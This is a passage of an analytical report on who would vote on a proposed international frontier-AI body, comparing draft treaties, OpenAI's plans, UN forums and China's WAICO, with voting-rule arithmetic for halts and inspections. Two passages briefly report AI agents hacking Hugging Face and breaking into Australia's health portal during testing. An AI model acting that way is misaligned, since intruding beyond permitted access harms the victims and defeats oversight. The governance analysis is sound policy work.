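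Donors can also bypass the Board. Sassmannshausen reports that the United States increasingly makes health agreements directly with individual recipient governments. In those talks, a small African state has no group vote and no charities or other governments beside it. If it refuses the American terms, it alone loses the money.

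## Seats for other states in plans for an international AI body, 2023 to 2026

No international board governs frontier AI. Since 2023, governments have created two advisory forums at the United Nations and a separate China-led organisation. Companies, former politicians and researchers have proposed several governing boards, but they have written mostly about what an AI body should inspect or limit, and much less about which countries would vote on its board.

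### The proposals of 2023

In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. They wanted an international authority to inspect the largest AI projects, require audits, test whether companies met safety standards and restrict the release of some systems. That year The Elders, a group of former political leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, called for a new AI body under a treaty, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA as models. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also said he favoured such an agency but that only member states could create one.

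These plans all borrowed the idea of inspection from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but none settled who would sit on the AI body's board. That was a large gap, since governments had argued over the IAEA's board seats for much of 1955 and 1956.

Copying the agency's formula, which reserves ten seats for the most advanced members, would not easily fill the gap either. By Stanford HAI's count, only six countries produced a notable AI model in 2025, with Hong Kong included in China. An AI board that ranked countries by notable models would have to give at least four of the ten seats to countries that produced none that year.

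*International Governance of Civilian AI*, published by Robert Trager and colleagues in August 2023, proposed an organisation that would certify states rather than companies, by checking whether each country's regulators enforced international standards. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

Trager and colleagues took aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering as precedents, but mostly did not specify who would sit on the board. Those precedents differ widely in how they treat excluded states. In 2023 the aviation agency had a council of 36 members, elected by its full assembly. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the rules against money laundering, had about forty members and decided by consensus. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and most of the countries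 it lists have no seat.

The difference would matter a great deal to a poor state, because a certifying body could cut off its trade. If a country remains uncertified until the board approves it, any group large enough to block a decision can keep that country out of the market.

### A council of two

The most detailed plan came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, contains the text of a treaty to prevent this. Scher and colleagues offer the treaty as an illustrative draft and accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. They published the plan again in a conference's proceedings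 in July 2026.

The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training would need permission above 10^22 FLOP and be illegal above 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the proposed maximum. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

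These limits would affect universities and companies in many countries, but the Executive Council governing the system would at first have only two members, the United States and China.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Set overall policy and the budget | Executive Council, by consensus | The United States or China |
| Appoint the Director-General, who heads the technical staff | Executive Council, by consensus | The United States or China |
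| Approve a challenge inspection, which investigates a suspected breach | Executive Council, by consensus | The United States or China |
| Change technical definitions and inspection rules | Technical staff, through the Director-General | The United States or China |
| Make an urgent change to the limits | Director-General alone, for 30 days | The United States or China, when it comes up for renewal |
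| Permit a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | Either country's inspectors |

With two members and a consensus rule, the blocking minority is one (2 − 2 + 1). The provision in the last row gives each of the two countries a veto over AI in third countries as well as over the other's. If a French laboratory wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. An American laboratory would need the same two approvals. France would have no say over either run.

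The Director-General can make urgent changes to the training limits, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research. A change can take effect at once if waiting would create a security risk, but it lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, which requires the consent of both countries. The draft is less clear about whether a Council member can block a change during those thirty days. One clause keeps the change in force for that long, while another gives each member a veto over any decision by the technical staff.

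Suppose the Director-General lowered the threshold for permission from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP. A Brazilian laboratory planning a run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP could have started freely the day before, but would now need the two inspectors' approval. Brazil could neither suspend the change nor vote on its renewal. If the United States and China both approved the change, the new threshold would stay. If either let it lapse, the laboratory would still have been delayed by a month.

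### What the other parties could do

The Council could invite "selected additional Parties" to its deliberative sessions. They could join the debate and receive the sensitive information they needed to take part, but the draft gives them no vote.

This is less than a comment-only seat, which its holder has by right, as Ghana and Tunisia did on the atomic agency's Board in 1962. Under the draft, the United States and China would choose whom to invite and could leave out a government that criticised them. The information might still be worth having, because a government that saw intelligence about secret AI projects could judge for itself whether the treaty was working, which few governments can do now.

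The Council's members would fund the regular budget, so other countries would not have to pay for the system, but they also could not threaten to withhold contributions. The draft provides for no assembly where they could pass a resolution or reject a budget.

A country that disliked these terms could refuse to join, but the draft would then deny it AI chips and the factories that make them wherever these could contribute to superintelligence without supervision. Scher and colleagues also mention sanctions against states that stay out, and security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for those that join.

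Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes ordinary membership difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept the rules through a separate arrangement, as it already accepts International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan would then open its chip industry to inspection without being one of the parties that the Council can invite to speak.

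### Does the Council resemble the atomic agency's Board?

Scher and colleagues write that their Council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors". The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no board, so they must mean the International Atomic Energy Agency's. The Council and that board have similar work, since both oversee inspectors, choose a director-general and deal with the budget.

The atomic agency's Board and the proposed Council have almost opposite memberships. The Board has 35 members, none with a veto. Of these, 22 are elected, and normally 29 have no nuclear weapons. The Council would have two members, both frontier states, and either could block any decision. Even the American draft of 1955 gave six of 16 seats to elected members.

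The Council looks more like the US-Soviet arrangements for mutual missile inspection, which Scher and colleagues also cite as precedents. But those treaties limited only the weapons of the countries that ran them, while the AI treaty would limit everyone.

Scher and colleagues take their challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member of that convention can request an inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within twelve hours to stop it. That takes 31 votes, so 11 members can ensure that the inspection happens. Under Article III of the AI draft, however, the Council must approve an inspection, so either the United States or China could refuse one on its own territory.

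### The case for a small council

Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for the small Council. The first is that AI changes quickly, and a treaty is easier to adjust if few governments have to agree. The second is that no agreement would work without the United States and China, and neither is likely to let a majority of other countries decide its AI policy.

They also estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The six-month estimate may already be too long, since Raschka put the best downloadable Chinese model only about three months behind the best closed models in December 2026.

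The second estimate also supports giving other countries a larger role, because the two powers need their cooperation if they could undo the halt within a couple of years. Bräuninger's argument for voting by groups applies here, because governments are more likely to carry out a decision that their own group has accepted. Scher and colleagues rely more on inducements and pressure. These might be enough while a few countries control the supply of advanced chips, but relying on them would become harder if other countries learned to make the chips.

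In one respect, the draft treats excluded states better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The draft would forbid every country, including the United States and China, to train larger models. A government that mainly fears superintelligence might accept having no vote in return for that ban. The two frontier states would still have an advantage, because existing models could stay in use even if it would be illegal to train them again.

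Scher and colleagues expect that the Council might also admit states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, would have a good claim to a seat, but Kenya would not. Because the Council decides by consensus, every new member would gain a veto, so existing members have a strong reason to admit very few. A majority rule, or votes by groups, would let the Council admit more countries with less disadvantage to its founders.

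### Votes for investors

The research group Forethought has proposed another model, in which countries would develop advanced AI together. Its plan distinguishes founding members from countries that would join later by invitation. The precedent is Intelsat, which the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to build the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat is a useful comparison because it combined clear American leadership with some protection for the partners.

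Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment. Under the 1964 agreement the American company Comsat had about 61 percent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. For a list of important decisions, it also needed the support of partners with another 12.5 percent of the total. The other members together had 39 percent, so they could block one of these decisions if members with more than about 26.5 percent, roughly two-thirds of the partners' votes, refused to support it.

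A country needed 1.5 percent of the investment to get a seat on Intelsat's governing committee, though countries could pool their shares and send one representative, as in an IMF constituency. This rule alone did not help small countries much. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited any one member to 40 percent of the votes. It also let groups of at least five countries from the same region share a seat however little they had invested, but there were few of these seats and votes still depended on investment.

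An AI project with the 1964 rules would give its partners more power than the draft treaty gives anyone outside the Council. But to use that power, they would have to be invited, pay their share and then refuse in large numbers. Countries outside the project would have no vote, though they might have the most reason to worry about it. Frontier AI also costs far more than the early satellites did, so allocating votes by investment could leave even fairly rich members with a very small share of the votes.

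### OpenAI's plans of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI again raised the idea of an international body, this time in a more openly American form. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the United States could use its lead in AI to build a global mechanism in which China might take part. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) compares such a body to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

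Altman and Pachocki (2026) set out OpenAI's general plan in *Built for broad benefit* on 8 June. They want an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects, reduce the risk of catastrophe and make joint action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They also want many countries to be able to build AI and "hold power", but they propose no seats or voting rule for the organisation.

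The lack of a decision rule in OpenAI's plan is especially important for a slowdown. Companies can now continue frontier development unless somebody stops them, so a failed vote would change nothing. If the organisation decided by consensus, the United States could prevent a slowdown even if every other member wanted one. If it decided by majority, excluded states could outvote the frontier states, which might then ignore the decision or leave. Until the plan addresses this problem, nobody can tell whether the organisation could slow development.

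In early July Altman was more specific about what other countries would gain. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his proposal for a "US-led international forum" of governments, independent technical experts and others. It would set standards, assess capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules.

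The plan offers excluded states access in exchange for compliance. It resembles the nuclear fuel reserves that many developing countries resisted in 2009 because they feared losing the right to enrich uranium. A government that needs frontier AI for its hospitals or cyber defences might still accept. But once it depended on the supply, a change in the forum's rules could hurt it badly, which would give it even more reason to want a vote. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the plan, because the forum would distribute its models.

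On 21 September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI repeated the demand for American leadership and called for compatible national and international standards, common ways of measuring AI systems, and shared rules for reporting incidents.

### Replies from outside the frontier

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist in Britain, answered Altman within days in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026). They called for an international AI agency and argued that AI was too important to leave to a handful of companies or a small number of powerful states. Their objection therefore applies to both a US-led forum and a council of two.

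Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, had made a similar argument as chair of The Elders. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, she rejected voluntary agreements between companies and "a small number of nations", according to The Elders, and asked for binding rules agreed by the whole world. In September 2026, she and Ahmet Üzümcü, a Turkish diplomat, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026).

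From 2010 to 2018, Üzümcü ran the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its council is a useful alternative to the atomic agency's Board. All 41 members are elected. Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, Eastern Europe five, and Western Europe and its allies ten. The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. Within the regional shares, 16 seats normally go to the countries with the most important chemical industries.

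A substantive decision in the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 28, so 14 members can block it by withholding their votes. Africa and Latin America have 16 seats between them, enough to block a decision without help from other regions. No country has a veto. An AI board on this pattern could reserve places for frontier states inside their regions and still leave excluded states with a blocking minority. Persuading the United States and China to join would be hard. The Chemical Weapons Convention required its members to give up weapons that most of them no longer wanted, while both countries regard frontier AI as vital to their economies and their security.

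### The United Nations panel and Dialogue

The UN has given excluded states a forum where they can speak about AI. In 2024 its advisory body on AI examined seven major AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI.

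The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals and do not represent their governments. No more than two may have the same nationality, so the United States and China can have at most four between them. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, the largest frontier state, voted against with Paraguay, but excluded states could easily outvote it on this decision.

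They won a panel that can only advise. Its reports summarise the evidence and may be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. The panel released its first report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the report documented human rights violations and growing harm to women and children, and stressed the urgent need for safeguards.

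Governments attend the Dialogue alongside companies, academics and civil society, as Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes. Every UN member can speak there, but the meeting ends with a co-chairs' summary that nobody has to act on. Guterres also announced a Global Fund for AI at the meeting, and a network to help countries build their own AI skills. The fund would eventually need a way to decide who gets the money, and its donors and recipients could then have the same dispute over seats as those of the environment and health funds.

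Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can bind a frontier developer. Among UN bodies, the Security Council comes closest, because it can order states to act when it finds a threat to peace, and those states could then regulate their companies. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. The elected members can also block a resolution if enough of them withhold their votes, though they would more often want to pass a restriction on AI than prevent one.

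A treaty could go further than either forum. The Stack, a technology news site, reports signs that UN leaders want the next Dialogue, in May 2027, to start considering one. But agreement looks difficult, and Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* quotes a speaker in Geneva who called it "almost impossible" among 193 member states. She also doubted that governments could create the UN today, with AI capability concentrated in so few countries.

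### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founding members. China is the only frontier state that has signed. Under the agreement, WAICO will be based in Shanghai and independent of any government.

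Excluded states can join WAICO more easily than they can join many Western-led bodies. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 AI initiatives shortly before the signing. Groups such as the Global Partnership on AI admit countries that share certain values, including democracy and human rights. WAICO planned to admit any sovereign state without such a test, and its programme gave priority to helping countries that have fallen behind in AI.

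Guey and colleagues also scored each initiative out of five, giving one point each for a founding charter, permanent staff, its own funding, a voting procedure and a clearly defined membership. WAICO received one point, tied with China's earlier AI initiative for the lowest score, while the UN panel and Dialogue together received three. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so they had no obvious reason to make the Chinese proposal look unfinished. They noted that nobody had yet settled who would pay and who would make decisions.

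The July agreement has since supplied a founding treaty and a list of members, which would raise the score. The voting rule matters more for the smaller members, but Xinhua's account of the agreement does not mention one. Open membership is compatible with either one vote per member or votes based on contributions, as at the IMF. Under the first rule, China would have one of the founders' 29 votes, and 15 refusals would block a decision that needed a simple majority. Under the second, China might be able to decide most questions alone.

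WAICO could bind at most one of the two frontier states, China; American companies are outside it. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, describes the agreement as a treaty, and a treaty can create duties for the countries that join it. China could therefore accept limits on its AI companies and enforce them under Chinese law. But WAICO's announced aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair, and there is no sign so far that it can inspect or stop a developer.

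Chinese institutions have also supported a larger role for the UN. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a group whose two leaders work in Beijing and at the University of Cambridge, proposes a global system with the UN at its centre and lists WAICO as a Chinese contribution to global governance. China can support both a larger UN role and WAICO without giving up much, since it has a veto in the Security Council and founded and hosts WAICO. Membership of WAICO may bring an excluded state training and technology, but it has not yet given any such state a vote on what China's most advanced developers may build.

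### The UN debate of September 2026

Demands for a voice grew at the General Assembly in September 2026, two months after AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test run. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, the scientific panel warned on 21 September that existing safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Finland and Norway are rich countries without frontier models of their own, so the demand for more control comes from rich states as well as poor ones.

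Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell speech the next day. The presidents of France and Finland also pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The other governments could not overrule him by vote, because none of the bodies they had created could give the United States orders.

On 23 September Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The companies could put their case directly to the five states with vetoes, but like most UN members they had no vote in the Council.

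Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted governments to act at home, through measures such as licences for AI developers, liability for harm, and national market bans on companies that fail basic safety requirements. An excluded state can adopt these without a seat on any international board, although a small market gives it little leverage over a large company.

The table grades the checks on frontier developers that the main plans and bodies offer excluded states. None of them lets these states delay a decision, although a right to do so for a few weeks would be a much smaller concession from the frontier states than a veto.

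| Plan or body | Seats for excluded states | Power over frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| "IAEA for AI" proposals, 2023 | Not settled | None so far |
| Certification of states, 2023 | Largely left open | None so far |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 2025 | Places in debates when the Council invites them | Comment |
| Intelsat-style project | Membership by invitation, with votes by investment if it follows Intelsat | Veto on important decisions if enough partners refuse together; none for states outside |
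| OpenAI's plans, 2026 | Places in a US-led forum, with no voting rule | Comment |
| UN scientific panel | None, since experts serve as individuals | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | A place for every UN member | Comment |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Open membership, with voting rights still unclear | None over American developers; not settled for Chinese ones |

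## What excluded states could veto, delay or comment on in a frontier AI body

No current plan combines real power over frontier developers with a fixed number of votes for excluded states. Earlier boards show what such votes might do, but the effect of a voting rule depends on how many seats each side holds, so this section compares rules using an imaginary board with set seat numbers.

### A board of 20 seats

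The following board is only an illustration. It has 20 members with one vote each, and all of them vote. Four seats belong to frontier states. Only the United States and China clearly qualify today, so the other two might go to the next most advanced countries, such as France. Four more belong to states that supply chips or host large amounts of computing power, such as the Netherlands. Regional constituencies of excluded states hold the remaining 12.

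Under a simple majority, a proposal needs 11 votes and ten refusals block it. The 12 constituencies can pass anything if they agree, even if the other eight members object. Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal needs 14 votes, so the 12 need two allies, and seven refusals block it. Voting by group would require three of the four frontier states, three of the four suppliers and seven of the 12 constituencies. Six constituencies could then block a proposal, but so could two frontier states or two suppliers.

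Suppose all eight frontier and supplier states on the board vote to raise the limit on how large a model anyone may train, and in a separate vote oppose halting a training run.

| Rule | Constituencies that must refuse to stop the higher limit | Votes the 12 need from the other eight to order the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 10 | None |
| Two-thirds | 7 | 2 |
| Majority in each group | 6 | 6 (three from each group of four) |

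A stricter voting rule makes it easier for excluded states to block a higher limit and harder for them to order a halt. A simple majority suits them best if they stay united. If they don't, frontier and supplier states need to win over only three of the 12 to raise the limit. That would probably not be difficult, since excluded states split in the atomic agency's votes on Iran. If states voted by group, the frontier states would need seven constituencies.

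Voting by groups is almost useless to excluded states that want to halt a training run, because two frontier states can block the halt and the run is probably taking place in one of them.

### Many votes to loosen a limit, few to halt

A treaty could use different voting rules for different decisions. For example, raising a limit might need a majority in each group, while halting a run might need only a simple majority. Six constituencies could then block an increase, and any 11 members could halt a run.

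The main argument for this asymmetry is that wrongly halting a run is easier to undo than wrongly allowing a company to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer of a halted run loses time and money but can resume later, whereas nobody can get published weights back. Scher and colleagues accept this in their draft treaty. They would forbid large modifications to models already published, but they consider it infeasible to stop people from using them.

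The people harmed may also live far from the developer. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) writes that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Australia's public health system in June 2026. He says OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox. Though a rich country, Australia had no vote on how OpenAI tested or supervised its agents.

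However, halts can hurt excluded states too. Their hospitals may be waiting for the new model, and their banks may need it to find security flaws before criminals do. A majority could also misuse a halt. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine this danger in a proposal to build limits into AI chips. Each chip would contain a security processor that enforced a set of rules, and governments would update the rules together. If a large majority could do this without a major state's consent, it might slow down the chips or models which that state mainly used, or try to force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. (For a vote that needs *k* of *n*, they put the votes a state needs to block alone at *n* − *k*, but it needs one more. On the board of 20, six refusals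 still leave the 14 votes that a two-thirds rule requires.)

Aarne and Petrie also consider the opposite asymmetry, in which governments could only loosen the rules, so chip owners would never have to fear new and abusive restrictions. They doubt that this is wise in most cases, because new evidence of danger may require new restrictions, but they can imagine it working if the first rules were very strict.

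Ending a halt would also need a majority in each group, because it loosens a restriction. Suppose 11 constituencies vote for a halt and five of them later change their minds. The remaining six could keep the halt in place for years, even though 14 of the 20 members want to lift it.

Giving halts an expiry date would solve this. A simple majority could order a halt for 30 days, and extending it would take 14 votes. Excluded states voting together could delay a run, but they would need at least two other members' votes to extend the halt. Frontier states would have less reason to fear a 30-day halt than a permanent one ordered by simple majority, and the board would still have time to look at the evidence.

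### When the limit loosens by itself

A fixed limit on computation, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, may allow more risk over time because developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount of computation. To hold the risk steady, the board would have to keep lowering the limit, and every failed vote to lower it would help developers. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training.

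If the treaty limits computation, a veto over raising the limit would gradually lose its value, so excluded states need a low voting threshold for tightening the limit as well as for ordering a halt. Consensus would be the worst rule for them here. Aarne and Petrie point out that when everyone must agree to a new restriction, the member most willing to take risks decides how much risk all the others bear.

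Under Aarne and Petrie's chip proposal, each set of rules could expire after perhaps three months, and the chips would lock unless governments had signed new rules or extended the old ones. Developers would then need votes to keep working. On the board of 20, if an extension took a simple majority, ten refusals would lock the chips. Aarne and Petrie worry that members could use this power to "hold the entire system hostage". They suggest letting a majority of the approving governments extend the existing rules, but requiring all of them to approve any change.

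Smaller states would have one approval between them, which they would use as a bloc. This could amount to a veto over changes, but perhaps 150 governments would share it. A few large members might control it, as Canada controls its group at the International Monetary Fund.

### Eight decisions and their precedents

| Decision | If the vote fails | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a limit | The old limit stays | Seabed mining code |
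| Approve one training run or release | Depends on whether silence counts as approval | Seabed mining applications |
| Order a halt | The run continues | Seabed emergency orders |
| Inspect a frontier state | Depends on whether the inspection needs approval | Chemical weapons inspections |
| Admit a new frontier state | It stays outside | China's seat on the atomic agency's Board |
| Set the budget or pay for access | No new money | Global Fund grants |
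| Choose the director | The post stays vacant, or a deputy fills it | Global Fund, 2006 |
| Amend the charter | The old charter stays | Atomic agency's 1999 amendment |

### Limits, training runs and releases

A veto over higher limits would let excluded states keep the largest models illegal, or demand something before agreeing, such as independent safety tests. But a frontier state might go ahead anyway. Every member of the seabed Council can block the mining code, and The Metals Company responded to the long delay by applying for an American licence. A power to delay would give governments time to study the case for a higher limit without letting them block it permanently. A right to comment would let them ask developers to explain publicly why they needed a higher limit, but the limit could rise even if the answer did not satisfy them.

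On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Unless governments join such an agreement, excluded states will have no right even to comment on those limits, the decision that may affect them most.

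A body that approves individual training runs could have a great many to review. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a run that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete in about a week would be large enough to need permission. Many universities and small companies could carry out runs of that size. A board that meets every few months cannot vote on each one, so experts would have to decide most cases and send only the largest to the board.

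The seabed rule, which approves recommended applications by default, would leave excluded states with little power. If each large training run instead needed a majority in every group, six constituencies could block any run. That would be a strong veto, but to use it well, they would have to judge the technical file for each run while a frontier government lobbied them hard.

A temporary hold may suit these cases better. For example, any four of the 12 constituencies could delay a release for 30 days while independent experts ran more tests. The hold should apply only to releases or very large training runs. Thirty days would matter little to a company whose training takes many months, but would make a one-week university project take five times as long.

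Comments could also be more useful here than on general limits, because excluded states know things about their own countries that a developer may not. A government could point out that the safety tests did not cover its main language, or that its power stations still use a type of software the model can attack. The developer might fix such a problem voluntarily.

### Halts and inspections

Excluded states would gain little from a veto over halts, because blocking a halt helps the developer. They need enough votes to order a halt. On the seabed Council, three investors can block an emergency order to stop a mine. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical staff can pause a training run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, but the United States or China can veto the staff's decisions.

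The same draft contains a better model for excluded states. If a government discovers a run above the legal limit, the run must stop, and it can resume only with the technical staff's approval. A treaty could extend this to legal runs where inspectors found one of several agreed warning signs. The run would stop automatically, and the board would vote on whether to restart it. Restarting would need a majority in each group, so six constituencies could keep the run stopped. Developers would then have a reason to avoid looking for warning signs, so independent inspectors would have to do the tests.

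The body would also have to decide whether inspections go ahead by default. Under the atomic agency's voluntary-offer agreements, excluded states cannot vote to open another site in a nuclear-weapon state. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes much closer to treating states equally, because a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. Under that rule, the board of 20 would need 15 votes to stop an inspection, so any six members could ensure it went ahead. Six constituencies could therefore send inspectors to an American or Chinese data centre even if both governments objected.

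The right to request an inspection of another member may be the strongest power that excluded states could get, but they might rarely use it. No member requested such an inspection during the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. Accusing another government is risky, especially if it is a large donor or trading partner. Regular or random inspections would spare small states from having to make accusations.

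Delay would mostly help the state under inspection, which could use the time to move chips or delete records. Excluded states should therefore want short deadlines. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every large group of AI chips within twelve hours of landing at an international airport. A comment-only seat would at least let excluded states question the inspectors about their findings.

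### Admitting a new frontier state

If India built a frontier model and asked for a frontier seat, the existing frontier states might want to keep a competitor out. Excluded states would have reason to admit India, because a developer inside the body would have to accept inspections. Some might also hope to gain frontier seats themselves later.

A fifth frontier seat would also make decisions harder to block. On a board of 21, a two-thirds majority would still be 14 votes, but blocking a decision would take eight refusals instead of seven. Within the frontier group, a majority would still be three votes, but blocking would take three refusals instead of two. The United States and China could no longer block decisions as a pair, which gives them another reason to oppose the new seat. In 1984, by contrast, China's new seat on the atomic agency's Board left the blocking minority unchanged.

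If excluded states could veto admission, they could demand that a newcomer accept inspections before taking its seat. But if they blocked admission for too long, a frontier developer would stay outside the rules. A delay with a fixed end would be safer. Scher and colleagues propose giving each government 120 days to locate and declare its large groups of AI chips, and the board could use the same period to check the declaration before granting full rights. The right to comment might matter most to the newcomer's neighbours, who could describe how its companies had behaved in their countries.

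### Money, the director and the charter

An AI body might pay for access programmes that give poorer countries computing time, chips or cheaper use of the best models. Excluded states could block unfair terms, just as four implementers can block a decision at the Global Fund, but they could not make a frontier state contribute. They would suffer most of the harm from a delay, as recipients did when the Green Climate Fund's Board deadlocked in 2018. By commenting, they can still improve how staff spend a fixed amount, as the Global Fund's members found during the cuts of 2025.

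A treaty could strengthen the excluded states' position by preventing any higher limit from taking effect until the board had passed the year's access budget. Frontier states would then also lose something if the budget failed. Aarne and Petrie mention a similar tactic, in which a group of governments might withhold an extension of the chip rules to win a fairer share of AI's benefits. But linking the two decisions would tempt poor governments to accept a dangerous limit in return for money they badly needed.

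The choice of director would matter more than at most international bodies if the director could change limits in an emergency, as under the thirty-day rule in Scher and colleagues' draft. With a two-thirds rule, seven constituencies could block a candidate. Similar blocks at the atomic agency and the Global Fund delayed appointments by about three months. Whether a delay helps excluded states depends on who runs the body in the meantime. If a deputy from a frontier state takes over, that state may be willing to wait. An AI body could make a long vacancy less likely by lowering the threshold after each failed vote, as the Global Fund now does. It could also require the director and deputy to come from different groups. If excluded states had no vote on the appointment, public hearings would at least let them question the candidates.

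A charter that is hard to amend makes it harder for frontier states to take away excluded states' seats, but also harder to correct mistakes. The atomic agency's 1999 amendment, for example, is still not in force. AI definitions will go out of date much faster than an allocation of seats, so a treaty might require a majority in every group to change seats and votes but set a lower threshold for technical annexes. An important change could then pass as a technical one. A new definition of "AI chip", for instance, could bring a whole country's universities under inspection. Excluded states could ask for a 30-day hold on changes to the annexes and a right to comment during it.

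Some protections might be worth more to excluded states than votes. Aarne and Petrie describe a basic set of permissions, comparable to a bill of rights, that would always allow computing below a certain scale. A small country's hospitals could then keep using modest models even if its government lost every vote. Aarne and Petrie think these permissions would be very hard to build into the first generation of such chips. They also find it difficult to write a precise rule that prevents future rules from favouring particular states.

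### Thirty days or ninety?

A hold has to last long enough for people to do something useful, but end before other developers release an equally capable model. The lag between closed models, which stay on the developer's computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long those developers might take.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had a lag of 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag grew to the 93 days that Raschka measured because no better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier models' lags on release ranged from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, with no steady trend.

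Other measures show open-weight models further behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. For cyber skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months.

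| Lag behind the best closed models | Length | Share taken up by a 30-day hold | Share taken up by a 90-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on release | 64 days | 47% | 141% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | 93 days | 32% | 97% |
| Average since January 2026 | About 120 days | 25% | 75% |
| Amazon Ergo on 3 December | 177 days | 17% | 51% |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | About 180 to 210 days | 14–17% | 43–50% |

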